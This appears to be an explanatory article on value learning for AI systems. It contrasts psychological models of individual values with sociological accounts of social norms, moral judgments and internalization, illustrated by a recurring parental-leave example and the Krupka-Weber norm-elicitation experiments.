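# Sociological models of morality in value learning for AI systems

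## Value learning, and two ways of explaining morality

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from their behavior, statements or feedback, so that it can act on those values. Researchers pursue it because nobody has managed to write down what humans care about in a form that a machine could safely follow. Most proposals model the individual mind and treat a person's choices as evidence of that person's desires. But people do many things because others expect them to and would think worse of them if they didn't, and sociologists have studied this side of morality for more than a century. Sociological and psychological explanations of morality start from different assumptions, and a value learner could in principle use either or both.

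### Inferring values from choices

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, quotes a definition by the AI researcher Nate Soares: the value learning problem is how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. Daniel Dewey had already given the idea a formal shape in 2011. His starting point is the utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is. Dewey's machine does not commit itself to one such function. It keeps a pool of candidates, each with a probability, and takes the action that does best on the weighted average:

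$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_U P(U \mid \text{evidence}) \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

Sotala finds this reasonable but very general, because it gives neither the machine nor its designers a way to judge whether a candidate is correct. Something has to connect what the machine observes with what the person values.

Value learning usually relies on reward inference, which works backward from observed choices to the goals that best explain them. Its main technical form is inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for what it does and searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behavior.

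Since people do not always pick what is best for them by their own lights, the standard model treats them as noisy choosers. The probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of that action to the person, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. For example, if a new father can claim either a short or a long parental leave, and the long one is worth one unit more to him, he has about a 73 percent chance of taking the long one when $\beta = 1$ and about a 95 percent chance when $\beta = 3$.

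A learner uses the same formula in reverse, to infer the father's values from his choices. Suppose it assumes $\beta = 1$ and begins with even odds between two hypotheses, that he values the long leave by one unit more and that he values the short leave by one unit more. If he takes the short leave, the probability of the second hypothesis rises to 73 percent, and if he does the same after his next child, it rises to 88 percent. The learner becomes more confident that he would rather be at work. That may be true, but he may also fear being passed over, if that is what happens to men in his office who stay away for months. The formula doesn't specify what goes into $Q$, so that fear is included in the same number as everything else he cares about.

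Learning from human feedback, the method used to train most chat assistants, applies much the same idea to judgments. People pick the better of two answers, a model learns to score answers in a way that predicts those picks, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers.

### Values as concepts colored by feeling

A psychological model of morality explains moral judgment and motivation by processes inside one person's mind. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) set out to give value learning such a model, because no proposal he knew of gave a satisfactory account of what human values are. The closest was the economists' preference ordering, in which a person prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or likes them equally. Economists can work with such orderings without knowing anyone's reasons. Real people's preferences are known to be inconsistent,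 but Sotala thinks it is a much bigger problem that this definition leaves out what happens inside the person's mind.

One of his examples is a task that psychologists give to small children. The child sees two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and gets the tray that they don't point at. Three-year-olds understand the rule but often point at the five anyway. An observer who inferred their preferences directly from their behavior would conclude that they want fewer treats. The same problem arises with a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants to stop wanting it. Wanting and liking also depend on distinct neural processes, so one can occur without the other. An ordering of choices doesn't capture this difference, although things that a person both wants and likes would seem to matter more than things the person merely craves.

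A bare preference ordering is also of little help when circumstances change. American law used to hold that a landowner owned everything above the land, to any height. After the airplane arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. This did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A learner that had stored only the old preference about land, without the reasons behind it, could not have made that revision. An ordering also does not explain how a person's values change.

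Sotala's alternative borrows reinforcement learning's distinction between the reward an agent gets in a state and the value of that state, which is the reward the agent can expect from then on. To learn efficiently, an agent has to group states that lead to similar rewards, and Sotala suggests that human concepts do this grouping. He defines human values as "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards", and holds that people come to value those concepts and situations for their own sake. The feeling attached to a concept, which psychologists call affect, would then be at least part of how the brain records the concept's value. Someone who was assaulted on a certain street may come to dread the street. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later grow anxious about any occasion where somebody might suggest one. The fear spreads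 backward from the event to the situations that lead up to it, much as a reinforcement learning program passes the value of a state back to the states that precede it.

A value learner built on this theory would first look for a person's sources of reward, such as food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and derive preferences from the map. If it was unsure about a scenario, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from actually living in it.

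The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. Sotala cites DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which learned to represent *Space Invaders* positions of similar value close together even when they looked different on the screen. This is evidence that a learning system can organize its concepts by value, but weak evidence that people do. Sotala acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make novel predictions.

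For morality, Sotala drew on the social intuitionist model. In *The emotional dog and its rational tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued that moral judgments usually come from quick, automatic intuitions, and that people then reason to support the verdict they have already reached. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Most people immediately say this was wrong. When asked why, they may mention birth defects, even though the story rules them out. In Sotala's terms, the concept of incest carries a strong negative feeling, and people condemn the act because of that feeling.

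Haidt called the model social because it plays down private reasoning and stresses social and cultural influences. Sotala takes over three processes by which, on Haidt's account, a culture shapes intuitions:

- Selective loss. Children may start out able to develop many kinds of moral intuition, and those that their culture does not emphasize grow weaker, as children lose the ability to tell apart sounds that their own language does not distinguish.
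- Immersion in customs. Temples in Orissa, in India, have zones of increasing purity: foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. A child who grows up finding its way through such rules may later find ideas like sacredness and asceticism self-evident.
- Peer socialization. Children pick up many intuitions from others of their age, and there may be a period, between about nine and fifteen, when immersion in a culture leads them to internalize its norms for good, that is, to follow them for their own sake.

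All three processes take the culture as given. The temple has its zones before the child arrives, and the model doesn't cover who drew them, who would stop a foreigner in the courtyard, or what would make the rule lapse. Sotala notes that people affect the values of those around them, and that deliberately changing a culture's customs could greatly change its values, but he says his proposed learner has no component to represent this. After a reviewer noted that the paper lacked an evaluation, he scored his framework on eight criteria, including how well it fits with knowledge from neighboring fields. On that criterion, he rated it "moderately integrated" with reinforcement learning, moral psychology and emotion research, and listed sociology among the fields that had "not yet been addressed at all".

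Another of his criteria is whether a model can follow values as they change. A learner that cannot might keep enforcing a person's old values after those values have changed, which Sotala calls value lock-in. He thinks his framework does well here because the brain keeps updating what it values in response to new rewards. That is a fair claim about one person's learning, but when the new rewards consist of other people's approval, the framework doesn't explain why those people have begun to approve of something else.

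A sufficiently general learner might not need built-in knowledge about groups. In 2015, Eren Sezener proposed searching all possible programs for the one that generates a person's rewards, giving simpler programs a higher starting probability. Such a search could in principle find any pattern, including a sensitivity to what other people think. Sotala objects that simplicity alone may not steer the search toward values that are plausible on other grounds. Knowledge about groups could conceivably help.

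### Morality as a fact about groups

A sociological model explains morality in terms of how a group's norms arise, who enforces them, and how they spread and change. (A social norm is, roughly, a rule that people keep because others expect them to.) Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, drew the same distinction that separates the two models in *Détermination du fait moral* (1906), a lecture to the French philosophical society. He distinguished the morality common to a group, which courts and the public use to judge people, from the version of it in each person's conscience. One person may feel civic duties strongly and family duties weakly, while another feels the reverse, and perhaps no conscience quite matches the morality of its time. Durkheim studied the common morality and left the personal versions to psychology.

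Durkheim then needed an external test for moral rules, since rules of hygiene and craft also govern what people do. He looked at what happens when somebody breaks the rule. A person who ignores the hygienic rule against contact with suspected sources of infection may fall ill, and the illness follows mechanically from the act. A person who kills is blamed and punished, but no analysis of the killing itself would find any blame in it. The blame and punishment come from the relation between the act and a rule that forbids it. Durkheim supports this with cases where the same act falls under different rules. Killing brings disgrace in ordinary times but not in war, when no precept forbids it. He calls these consequences sanctions, and he includes praise and honor for keeping a rule among them.

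The test works well enough for the father and his leave. If he stays away for five months, he will come back out of practice whatever anyone thinks of him, which resembles the illness. His colleagues may also conclude that he is not serious about his work, which is a sanction and reveals a rule in force in the office. In the noisy-choice formula, both effects would lower the value of the long leave, and we could not tell them apart from the resulting number.

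Many moral sanctions are as slight as this one. Bruno Karsenti, in *Durkheim and the Moral Fact*, explains that Durkheim regarded morality and law as two species of one genus, distinguished by who administers the sanction. An institution administers legal sanctions, while moral sanctions are "diffuse", spread through the group at large. The sociologist Patrick Pharo objects that some obligations carry no sanction for those who break them, so a test based on sanctions would overlook the acts by which people honor them. Karsenti replies that Durkheim did not care whether a given breach ran a real risk of punishment, or whether the person saw the risk, because the sanction serves to indicate that a rule is obligatory. This reply defends the definition but leaves a problem for the test, since an observer who has only visible sanctions to go by, whether a sociologist or a machine, would still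 miss those obligations.

Durkheim did not reduce morality to the fear of blame, either. He held against Kant that nobody can perform an act only because a rule commands it. The act must also seem desirable in some respect, and every moral act combines duty and attraction in some proportion. A person's values and the group's rules therefore overlap, and sanctions are not the only link between them. The father, for example, may partly believe in the rule that keeps him at his desk.

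Durkheim denied that this way of thinking makes prevailing opinion the final authority on right and wrong. Opinion can be full of ideas left over from the past and lag behind the real state of a society, and he thought a science of morality could correct such errors. A machine that simply learned current opinion would learn these errors too.

Sociologists later lost interest in morality as an explicit subject for about half a century. In *The New Sociology of Morality* (2013), Steven Hitlin and Vaisey called for a return to it, at a time when neighboring disciplines had taken it up. They argue that a distinctly sociological treatment would allow for cultures to differ over what morality contains, examine the social factors that precede and shape moral views, and study how morality matters in the settings where people live. *The Contours and Neighbors of the New Sociology of Morality* (2015)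 adds the circumstances in which moral beliefs change or persist. In *Back to the Future*, Hitlin and Vaisey quote a much stronger claim from Durkheim, that a people's morality is so closely tied to its social structure that one can infer the structure from the morality. Few would need to go that far. If even a weak form of the claim holds, a person's group membership is evidence about the rules that person lives under, even before the person has acted.

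In *What the Science of Morality Doesn't Say about Morality*, Gabriel Abend (2014) questions what psychologists and neuroscientists are entitled to claim from their work. He examines a statement by neuroscientists that research has shown morality to be "grounded in the brain". The question matters for value learning because designers who build on that science also adopt its choice of what to study. Abend's own historical work studies what he calls the moral background, which makes both conduct and rules possible. According to a notice from SASE, a scholarly society for socio-economics, he finds two such backgrounds in the history of American business ethics. One is scientific in outlook, relativist about morality and concerned with single decisions; the other is Christian, objectivist, and treats a person's life as a unity. Two merchants with different moral backgrounds might well follow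 the same rule about honest weights, and a record of their sales would not show the difference.

### From the group to the person and back

Social scientists face a version of the value learner's problem. James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory*, observed that their theories concern whole social systems while their data mostly come from individuals, through interviews and surveys. He wanted to explain the system by its members' actions, and he used a simple diagram to show what such an explanation must contain. Petri Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, labels its parts. The diagram has four points. A, at the upper left, is a social fact such as a law or a religious doctrine. B, below A, is what agents want, believe or have the opportunity to do. C, at the lower right, is what they do. D, above C, is the social fact to be explained. The first arrow runs down from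 A to B, the second across from B to C, and the third up from C to D. A fourth arrow, along the top from A to D, represents the large-scale connection that the other three are meant to explain.

Ylikoski illustrates the arrows with parental leave. Parliament changes the law on leave (A). The first arrow leads to workers having an opportunity to look after their small children (B), and the second leads to them working fewer hours in the year (C). He stops there because he only wants to explain what the arrows mean, but the example can be extended. Suppose that a father's office had an unwritten rule that a man who is serious about his job returns within two weeks. After the law changes, several fathers, including a manager, stay away for five months. Colleagues get used to covering for them and stop making remarks about long leave. Some years later, a man who returns after two weeks is the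 one who has to explain himself. This new norm is D, and the third arrow is the process by which the fathers' separate decisions led to it. The norm then becomes part of the situation that the next father faces, so it takes the place of A in the next round.

Coleman thought that sociologists had neglected the third arrow. His standard example was Max Weber's thesis that Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values, that these values changed their economic conduct, and that this conduct helped to bring about capitalism. Coleman complained that Weber was "almost totally silent" on how the conduct of many individuals combined into an economic system. Simply adding up what individuals do seldom explains the social outcome. If twelve fathers take the long leave in twelve different offices, each may remain an oddity in his own. If all twelve work in the same office, the old rule there will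 probably no longer hold, even though the fathers' desires and behavior could be identical in both cases.

Reward inference works backward along the second arrow, from what people do to what they want. Sotala's theory describes B, and Haidt's three processes cover part of the first arrow. The sociological model covers the rest of the first arrow, including who imposes sanctions on whom and for what, and all of the third.

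Each model depends on the other. Ylikoski notes that explanations of this form always assume something about psychology, because every route through the diagram crosses from B to C. Coleman warned against theories that begin with norms and treat a person as "a socialized element of a social system". Such theories leave no way even to ask about strain between the individual and society. A value learner built on such a theory would make a practical error, learning the office's two-week rule and mistaking it for what the father wants.

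*Explanation in Sociology and Coleman's Diagram* (2026) distinguishes the diagram from both theory and explanation. The diagram shows which links an account must have, but researchers still have to find out what those links are in a given case. Some of them may not be causal in the ordinary sense. Ylikoski argues that Coleman was wrong to treat the first arrow as straightforwardly causal. The leave law shows one way this could be so, since having the right to five months at home is part of what it means for the law to be in force.

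It remains unclear whether a value learner needs an explicit model of the group, or whether a good model of individuals and enough data about them would give it the same answers. If it does need a group model, its designers would also have to work out how to combine a model of norms and sanctions with a method designed to infer one person's desires at a time.

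## How values, social norms and moral judgments differ

The father in the parental leave example might go back to work after two weeks because he puts his career first, because he is following the office rule, or because he thinks it wrong to leave his work to other people. Each motive could lead him to act differently if his circumstances changed. If he moves to an office where fathers take five months, a father who was following the rule will probably take longer next time, while one who puts his career first may not. One who didn't want to burden his colleagues might stay at home for months if the new office hires a replacement. A value learner needs definitions of values, norms and moral judgments that help it predict these differences.

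### Values

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) lists ten definitions of "value", most of them from social psychology. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn called a value a conception of the desirable that influences how people choose among the available means and ends of action. The psychologist Milton Rokeach called it an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values is among the most widely used, added that values reach beyond specific situations and that people rank them by importance. The definitions differ on whether a value is a conception, a belief, a principle or a conviction, but they mostly agree that values guide behavior by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable.

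For value learning, the most useful parts of these definitions are generality, endurance and ranking. Together they make a value a fairly general and lasting priority that a person uses to judge many situations. This is narrower than Sotala's account, in which a value is a concept that evokes feelings because of past reward. His account could count the dread of one street as a negative value. The narrower definition excludes that dread but might include the concern for safety behind it.

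A general priority seldom settles what to do. Osman and d'Inverno give the example of an app for a community whose members help one another. Its members might understand fairness as not asking for more help than they volunteer. Suppose a second community adopts the app, and its volunteers look after older people. Most of the older people ask for help without volunteering, which the first community's rule would count as unfair, even though the volunteers want to help them. In this community, fairness means dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Members of both communities may value fairness equally, but a learner that had watched only the first and stored its rule as "fairness" would wrongly judge the older people in the second to be acting unfairly.

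Several of the ten definitions allow both individuals and groups to hold values. It is simpler to use "values" only for individuals and "norms" for what a group demands of its members.

### Social norms as conditional preferences

Durkheim identified moral rules by the sanctions that follow a breach, which left out obligations that nobody enforces. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines norms by people's expectations instead. On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it there on two conditions:

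- Empirical expectations. The person believes that enough other people follow the rule.
- Normative expectations. The person believes that enough other people think he or she ought to follow it. For some people this is sufficient. Others will follow the rule only if they also believe that those people might reward or punish them.

The preference is conditional, so it would disappear if the person stopped believing these things. This separates norms from habits. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but someone who saw everyone else without a coat would still wear one because it is cold.

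Conventions are harder to separate from norms, since they also depend on what others do. A trader on a stock exchange floor uses the same finger signals as the other traders to show how many shares she wants. If she makes up her own, nobody blames her, but she fails to buy her shares. Following a convention is in her interest once the others follow it. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict, so that a person who expects everyone else to comply may still be tempted not to. She classes fashions separately as descriptive norms, where people want to do what others do without believing that anyone expects it of them. The same behavior can fall into different categories in different groups. Casual dress on Fridays is optional in an office, whereas a street gang may punish a member who wears the wrong clothes.

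Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what a norm does to a person's preferences. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about her own payoff defects, since she does better that way whatever the other player does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation has a different ranking. She likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and she likes being cheated least. If we score these outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1, and she thinks that the other player will cooperate with probability $p$, she prefers to cooperate when

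$$4p + 1(1-p) > 2p + 3(1-p),$$

that is, when $p$ is greater than one half. (The scores are only an illustration, and other numbers with the same ranking would move the threshold.) She may therefore cooperate on Monday and defect on Tuesday with no change in what she wants, because she has met some cheats in between. A reward learner that left her beliefs about other players out of its model would conclude that she had become greedier.

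A person may also cooperate out of benevolence rather than to follow a social norm. Bicchieri suggests an experiment to tell these motives apart. The experimenter finds people who cooperate when they expect others to, then tells each of them that the other player will choose second and must do the opposite, so the participant has to either cheat or be cheated. A benevolent person should prefer to be cheated if the loss is moderate, while someone who was only following a norm of cooperation has no reason to accept that.

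A norm also does not have to show in behavior. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he studied them, repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and be owed a favor. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. These efforts make sense only if the Ik had a norm of reciprocity, but an observer who counted gifts and returned favors would have found very few and might have concluded that they had no such norm.

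The opposite case is a rule that everyone keeps and few people favor. Bicchieri describes women who wear a veil but dislike it and don't believe that women ought to wear it. Each woman thinks that the others wear it out of conviction and expect her to do the same. She takes their compliance as evidence of their faith, and her own compliance misleads them in the same way. Uniform behavior in such a group is almost no evidence of what its members privately favor.

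Most compliance is automatic, and Bicchieri calls her definition a "rational reconstruction", not a claim that people consult these conditions before they act. The expectations are dispositions that become apparent when something violates them. A man who always tells the truth may never have considered whether he would continue if everyone around him lied, and may find out only when someone asks. The definition is therefore hard for a value learner to apply, because it depends on what a person would do in circumstances that may never have occurred.

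### Moral judgments and Turiel's test

To make a moral judgment is to judge an act right or wrong, and most people who do so don't think the answer depends on local custom. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), the psychologist Elliot Turiel described an interview method based on this idea. The interviewer describes a child who hits another child, or a child who comes to school in pajamas, and asks whether the act was wrong. The interviewer then asks whether it would be all right if the school had no rule against it or the teacher allowed it. Even preschool children tend to say that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pajamas would be fine. Turiel concluded that people distinguish morality from convention early in life. In his account, moral judgments don't depend on rules or authorities and also apply in other places, and people justify them by appeal to harm, fairness or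 rights.

Researchers dispute whether these features go together. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias presented people in Brazil and the United States with offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, judged the acts to be wrong even where they were customary. These judgments meet Turiel's test but aren't based on harm. In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols found something similar for etiquette. People thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit into his glass before drinking from it, even if the host allowed it, and Nichols attributed this to disgust.

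Turiel's defenders reply that participants may see harm where the researchers have stipulated that there is none. Edward Royzman and colleagues found some support for this in 2015, when they re-examined Haidt's story of the brother and sister. Many people who condemned the pair did not believe that the affair could be as harmless as described. This is a good reply to the harmless cases, but it helps less with a 2007 study by Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues, who asked about acts that plainly caused harm, such as an officer whipping a drunken sailor. People were much more willing to accept the whipping when it took place three hundred years ago, when such punishments were normal, than when it took place today, so their judgments about a harmful act varied with the custom of the time.

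It seems safest to use Turiel's question only to find out whether a given person's judgment depends on a rule. The answer doesn't show what the judgment is about or what the person will do. One of Bicchieri's examples is a country where bribery is illegal and many people condemn it, but it is widespread and tolerated. A citizen might say that bribery would be wrong even if the law allowed it, and still pay the official when everyone else in the queue does. Turiel's question has the person judge from outside whether an act would still be wrong if the rule changed, whereas Bicchieri's conditions concern how the person acts when other people's behavior and expectations change.

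Bicchieri thinks moral norms require unconditional commitment, at least in principle. Someone who refrains from killing has reasons that don't depend on how many others refrain. In a footnote, however, she admits that even this commitment can give way. In a community where murder is common and most people condone it, a newcomer might resist at first but eventually take part, and she cites the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers. She resolves this by locating the difference between moral and social norms in people's attitudes rather than in the rules. The same rule can be a moral norm for one person and a social norm for another, so a value learner would have to classify rules separately for each person.

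### Measuring a norm apart from opinion

Researchers can learn people's opinions of an action by asking for them. A norm, however, depends on what people believe about one another's opinions, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but on average they thought that only half of other landlords would. Anyone who measured the norm by averaging the landlords' own opinions would have concluded that there was no norm against such tenants, while a landlord who went by his beliefs about the others might have thought that there was.

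*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) describes a way to pay people for reporting the norm rather than their own view. Participants read about a situation and rate every available action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then draws one action at random, and participants earn a bonus ($5 or $10, depending on the site) only if their rating of it matches the most common one in the session. This gives them a reason to guess what the others will say instead of giving their own opinion. Participants could match by coordinating on other patterns of answers, but a shared sense of what is appropriate is the obvious choice. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral middle option because participants might have coordinated on that instead.

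They applied the task to the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with an anonymous partner. In the standard version, the decider starts with all $10 and can give away any whole number of dollars. In a "bully" version, each person starts with $5, and the decider can give up to $5 or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions, so a person who cared only about the final amounts would choose the same division in each. But the ratings differed. On a scale converted to run from −1 to 1, keeping everything scored −0.80 in the standard version, where it means giving nothing, and −0.90 in the bully version, where it means taking $5 from the partner. The gap was wider for keeping $8, which scored −0.44 in the standard version and −0.67 in the bully version.

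To connect the ratings with behavior, Krupka and Weber assume that a person weighs money against appropriateness:

$$u(a) = \mu\,\pi(a) + \gamma\,N(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the money that the person ends up with after action $a$, and $N(a)$ is the action's appropriateness rating. The weight on each dollar is $\mu$, and the weight on doing what the group considers appropriate is $\gamma$. A person with $\gamma = 0$ always takes the most money. The estimates, 0.656 for $\mu$ and 1.858 for $\gamma$, come from the choices of 106 students who played one of the two versions and had taken no part in the rating task. The model fitted to these choices was the noisy-choice formula that reward inference also uses, with its consistency parameter fixed at 1.

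With these numbers, keeping all $10 in the standard version is worth 0.656 × 10 − 1.858 × 0.80, or about 5.07. An even split is worth 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.87, or about 4.90. The same calculation for some of the other divisions gives:

| Final division (decider, partner) | Rating, standard | Utility, standard | Rating, bully | Utility, bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | 5.07 | −0.90 | 4.89 |
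| $8, $2 | −0.44 | 4.43 | −0.67 | 4.00 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | 4.20 | −0.09 | 3.77 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 4.90 | 0.93 | 5.01 |

Keeping everything scores slightly higher than the even split in the standard version and slightly lower in the bully version, although the sums of money are identical. Since choices are noisy, the formula predicts a mixture in both. For every ten people who split evenly, it predicts that about twelve keep everything in the standard version and about nine in the bully version. In the experiment, 16 people kept everything and 8 split evenly in the standard version, while 16 kept everything and 18 split evenly in the bully version. The fit is excellent for the bully version and rather poor for the standard one. Neither is a forecast, because Krupka and Weber fitted the weights to these same choices. But they correctly predicted the direction of the change from the ratings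 alone, which came from different people.

The two weights also give the norm a dollar value. Moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one raises $N$ by 2, which is worth $2\gamma/\mu$ dollars, or $5.66. Krupka and Weber repeated the estimate with data from two earlier experiments by other teams and got $5.68 and $2.67. They describe the trade-off as fairly constant, which is true of the first two estimates, but the third is much lower and less precise.

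One of those earlier experiments let deciders leave with the $10 without playing, and their partners never learned that there had been anything to share. Most deciders left, and the average amount shared fell by about half. Leaving has the same outcome as playing and keeping everything, but participants in the rating task scored leaving at −0.07 and keeping everything at around −0.80. The deciders who left acted much like the Ik who mended their roofs at night. A learner that had inferred a taste for sharing from the standard game would not have predicted that most deciders would leave.

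The ratings appear not to depend on the rater's role. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) collected them separately from deciders, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found the same norms in all three groups.

The method covers normative expectations but not what people think others actually do. An average rating can also hide the absence of a norm. Giving away all $10 scored 0.18 in the standard version, which looks like mild approval, but 43 percent of raters called it very appropriate and 26 percent very inappropriate. The estimate of $\gamma$ can also mix personal values with deference to the group. Someone who believes in equal shares for private reasons will usually choose what the group approves of, and the estimate will attribute that choice to the norm.

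### When a norm becomes one's own

In Krupka and Weber's experiment, each decider divided the money alone in a hallway, dropped the partner's envelope into a sealed box and left. Most deciders gave something even though nobody could connect an envelope with the person who had filled it, so fear of blame is a poor explanation for why they gave. Some had presumably internalized the norm and followed it even with nobody watching. Internalized norms are hard to separate from values because they look very much like them.

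The sociologist Talcott Parsons based his theory of social order on the internalization of values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), he held that children absorb their society's common values from parents and other people close to them, until those values become part of their personality. Adults then conform because they want to, whatever the consequences, and feel guilt or shame at the thought of doing otherwise. If norms generally worked this way, a value learner could ignore groups, because people's desires would already include whatever their society demanded of them.

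The encyclopedia derives some testable predictions from Parsons's theory: norms change slowly and only through intensive interaction, people act on their own beliefs about what is right, and once people have internalized a norm, what they expect others to do makes no difference to them. The evidence for these predictions is mixed at best. New norms can form quickly among strangers, and people easily pick up the norms of a new position when they marry or when a student joins the faculty. People's own beliefs about what is right often fail to predict their behavior, and their beliefs about what others think is right predict it better. Lyle Warner and Melvin DeFleur's 1969 study of racial discrimination, for example, found that behavior depended mainly on what people thought society expected of them. The encyclopedia concludes that Parsons may have described moral norms, in the sense of unconditional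 imperatives, but that his account does not work as a general theory of social norms.

Dennis Wrong had objected to the theory on other grounds in *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* (1961). He thought that sociologists had confused internalizing a norm with obeying it. They had borrowed the idea of internalization from Freud, for whom a person with a strict conscience may be full of forbidden impulses and suffer for them. Wrong argued that internalizing a norm means feeling guilty when one breaks it, and that people who feel guilty still break norms. He also objected to the view that people mainly want approval, and held that they are social but never entirely socialized.

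If Wrong's account of internalization is correct, neither following a rule nor breaking it is strong evidence of whether someone has internalized it. A colleague who takes a long leave and feels terrible about it has internalized the office rule against it, while one who returns after two weeks to avoid remarks may not have. A learner that sees only their leave dates would misjudge both.

Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson treated internalization as a matter of degree in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017), whereas Parsons and Wrong had argued as if it were a fact about people in general. In their computer simulations, individuals live in groups, decide whether to contribute to a joint effort, and can punish those who don't. Each individual weighs material payoff against the value of acting as the norm prescribes, much as in Krupka and Weber's formula,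 but here the weight on the norm is an inherited trait that evolves over many generations. The weight started at zero and rose under a wide range of conditions, much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only contributing. Most individuals ended up with intermediate weights. Some runs also produced a few "oversocialized" individuals, who would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and a few "undersocialized" ones, who were immune to norms.

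The simulations show that a mixed population could have evolved under the model's assumptions, but they don't show how far any actual person has internalized a particular rule. They suggest that a value learner should not expect everyone to internalize rules to the same degree. In the formula, $\gamma$ probably differs from person to person, and the same $\gamma$ could reflect conscience in one person and caution in another.

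Surveys that return to the same people over several years offer evidence of a different sort. If people absorb a norm when they are young and keep it for good, their adult attitudes should be stable. If they keep adjusting to the people around them, their attitudes should drift as their surroundings change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote these two possibilities as simple models. With $y_{it}$ for the answer that person $i$ gives at time $t$, the active updating model is

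$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

and the settled dispositions model is

$$y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}.$$

In the updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, and any new influence $v_{it}$ carries forward into later answers. In the settled model, each person has a fixed baseline $U_i$, and influences move their answers away from it only temporarily. Both models allow many answers to change, so the way to tell them apart is to check whether the changes last. Suppose a woman disagrees that working mothers can have as warm a relationship with their children as other mothers, then agrees two years later. If she is updating, her second answer is the best guide to what she will say after another two years, and the first adds nothing. If she is settled, both answers are equally good guides, because each is a noisy reading of the same baseline.

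Kiley and Vaisey tested the models on 183 questions about attitudes and behavior from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same people three times over four years. They found the results more consistent with settled dispositions. Most of the apparent change was short-lived or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and more common in public behavior, such as churchgoing, than in private attitudes.

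Four years is a short time, however, and longer panels give a different impression. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels and a model in which each person can move steadily in one direction. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, this model did best on 297 of Lersch's 428 questions, and the settled model on only 112. But the average movement was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Edelmann and colleagues add that the updating model had in fact fitted most of Kiley and Vaisey's questions better, again with little lasting change on most of them. Both sides had counted the questions on which people change at all, without measuring how much they change. Edelmann and colleagues measured this on 609 questions from seven surveys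 in five countries, and found that change within persons was common but generally small compared with the differences between persons.

This favors the view that adults mostly keep their attitudes, but it is only indirect evidence of internalization. An adult who gives the same answer for ten years may hold the view for its own sake, or may have stayed among the same people with the same expectations. The surveys can't separate these explanations because they mostly recorded what people thought, not what they believed their neighbors thought. Change was more persistent in public behavior, which hints that surroundings matter. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that institutions and other people may sustain a new behavior better than a private wish for consistency does.

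A more direct test would follow people from one group to another. If the father moves to the office with five-month leaves, understands what his new colleagues expect, and still returns after two weeks, he no longer follows the old rule because of other people, so by Bicchieri's definition it is no longer a social norm for him. It may still not be a value, because values are general. If he puts work first in general, he should also work late and turn down holidays. If he has internalized only the rule about leave, he may do neither. A learner could in principle detect this difference, but only with evidence from several kinds of situation and more than one group.

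### How research on language technology uses the terms

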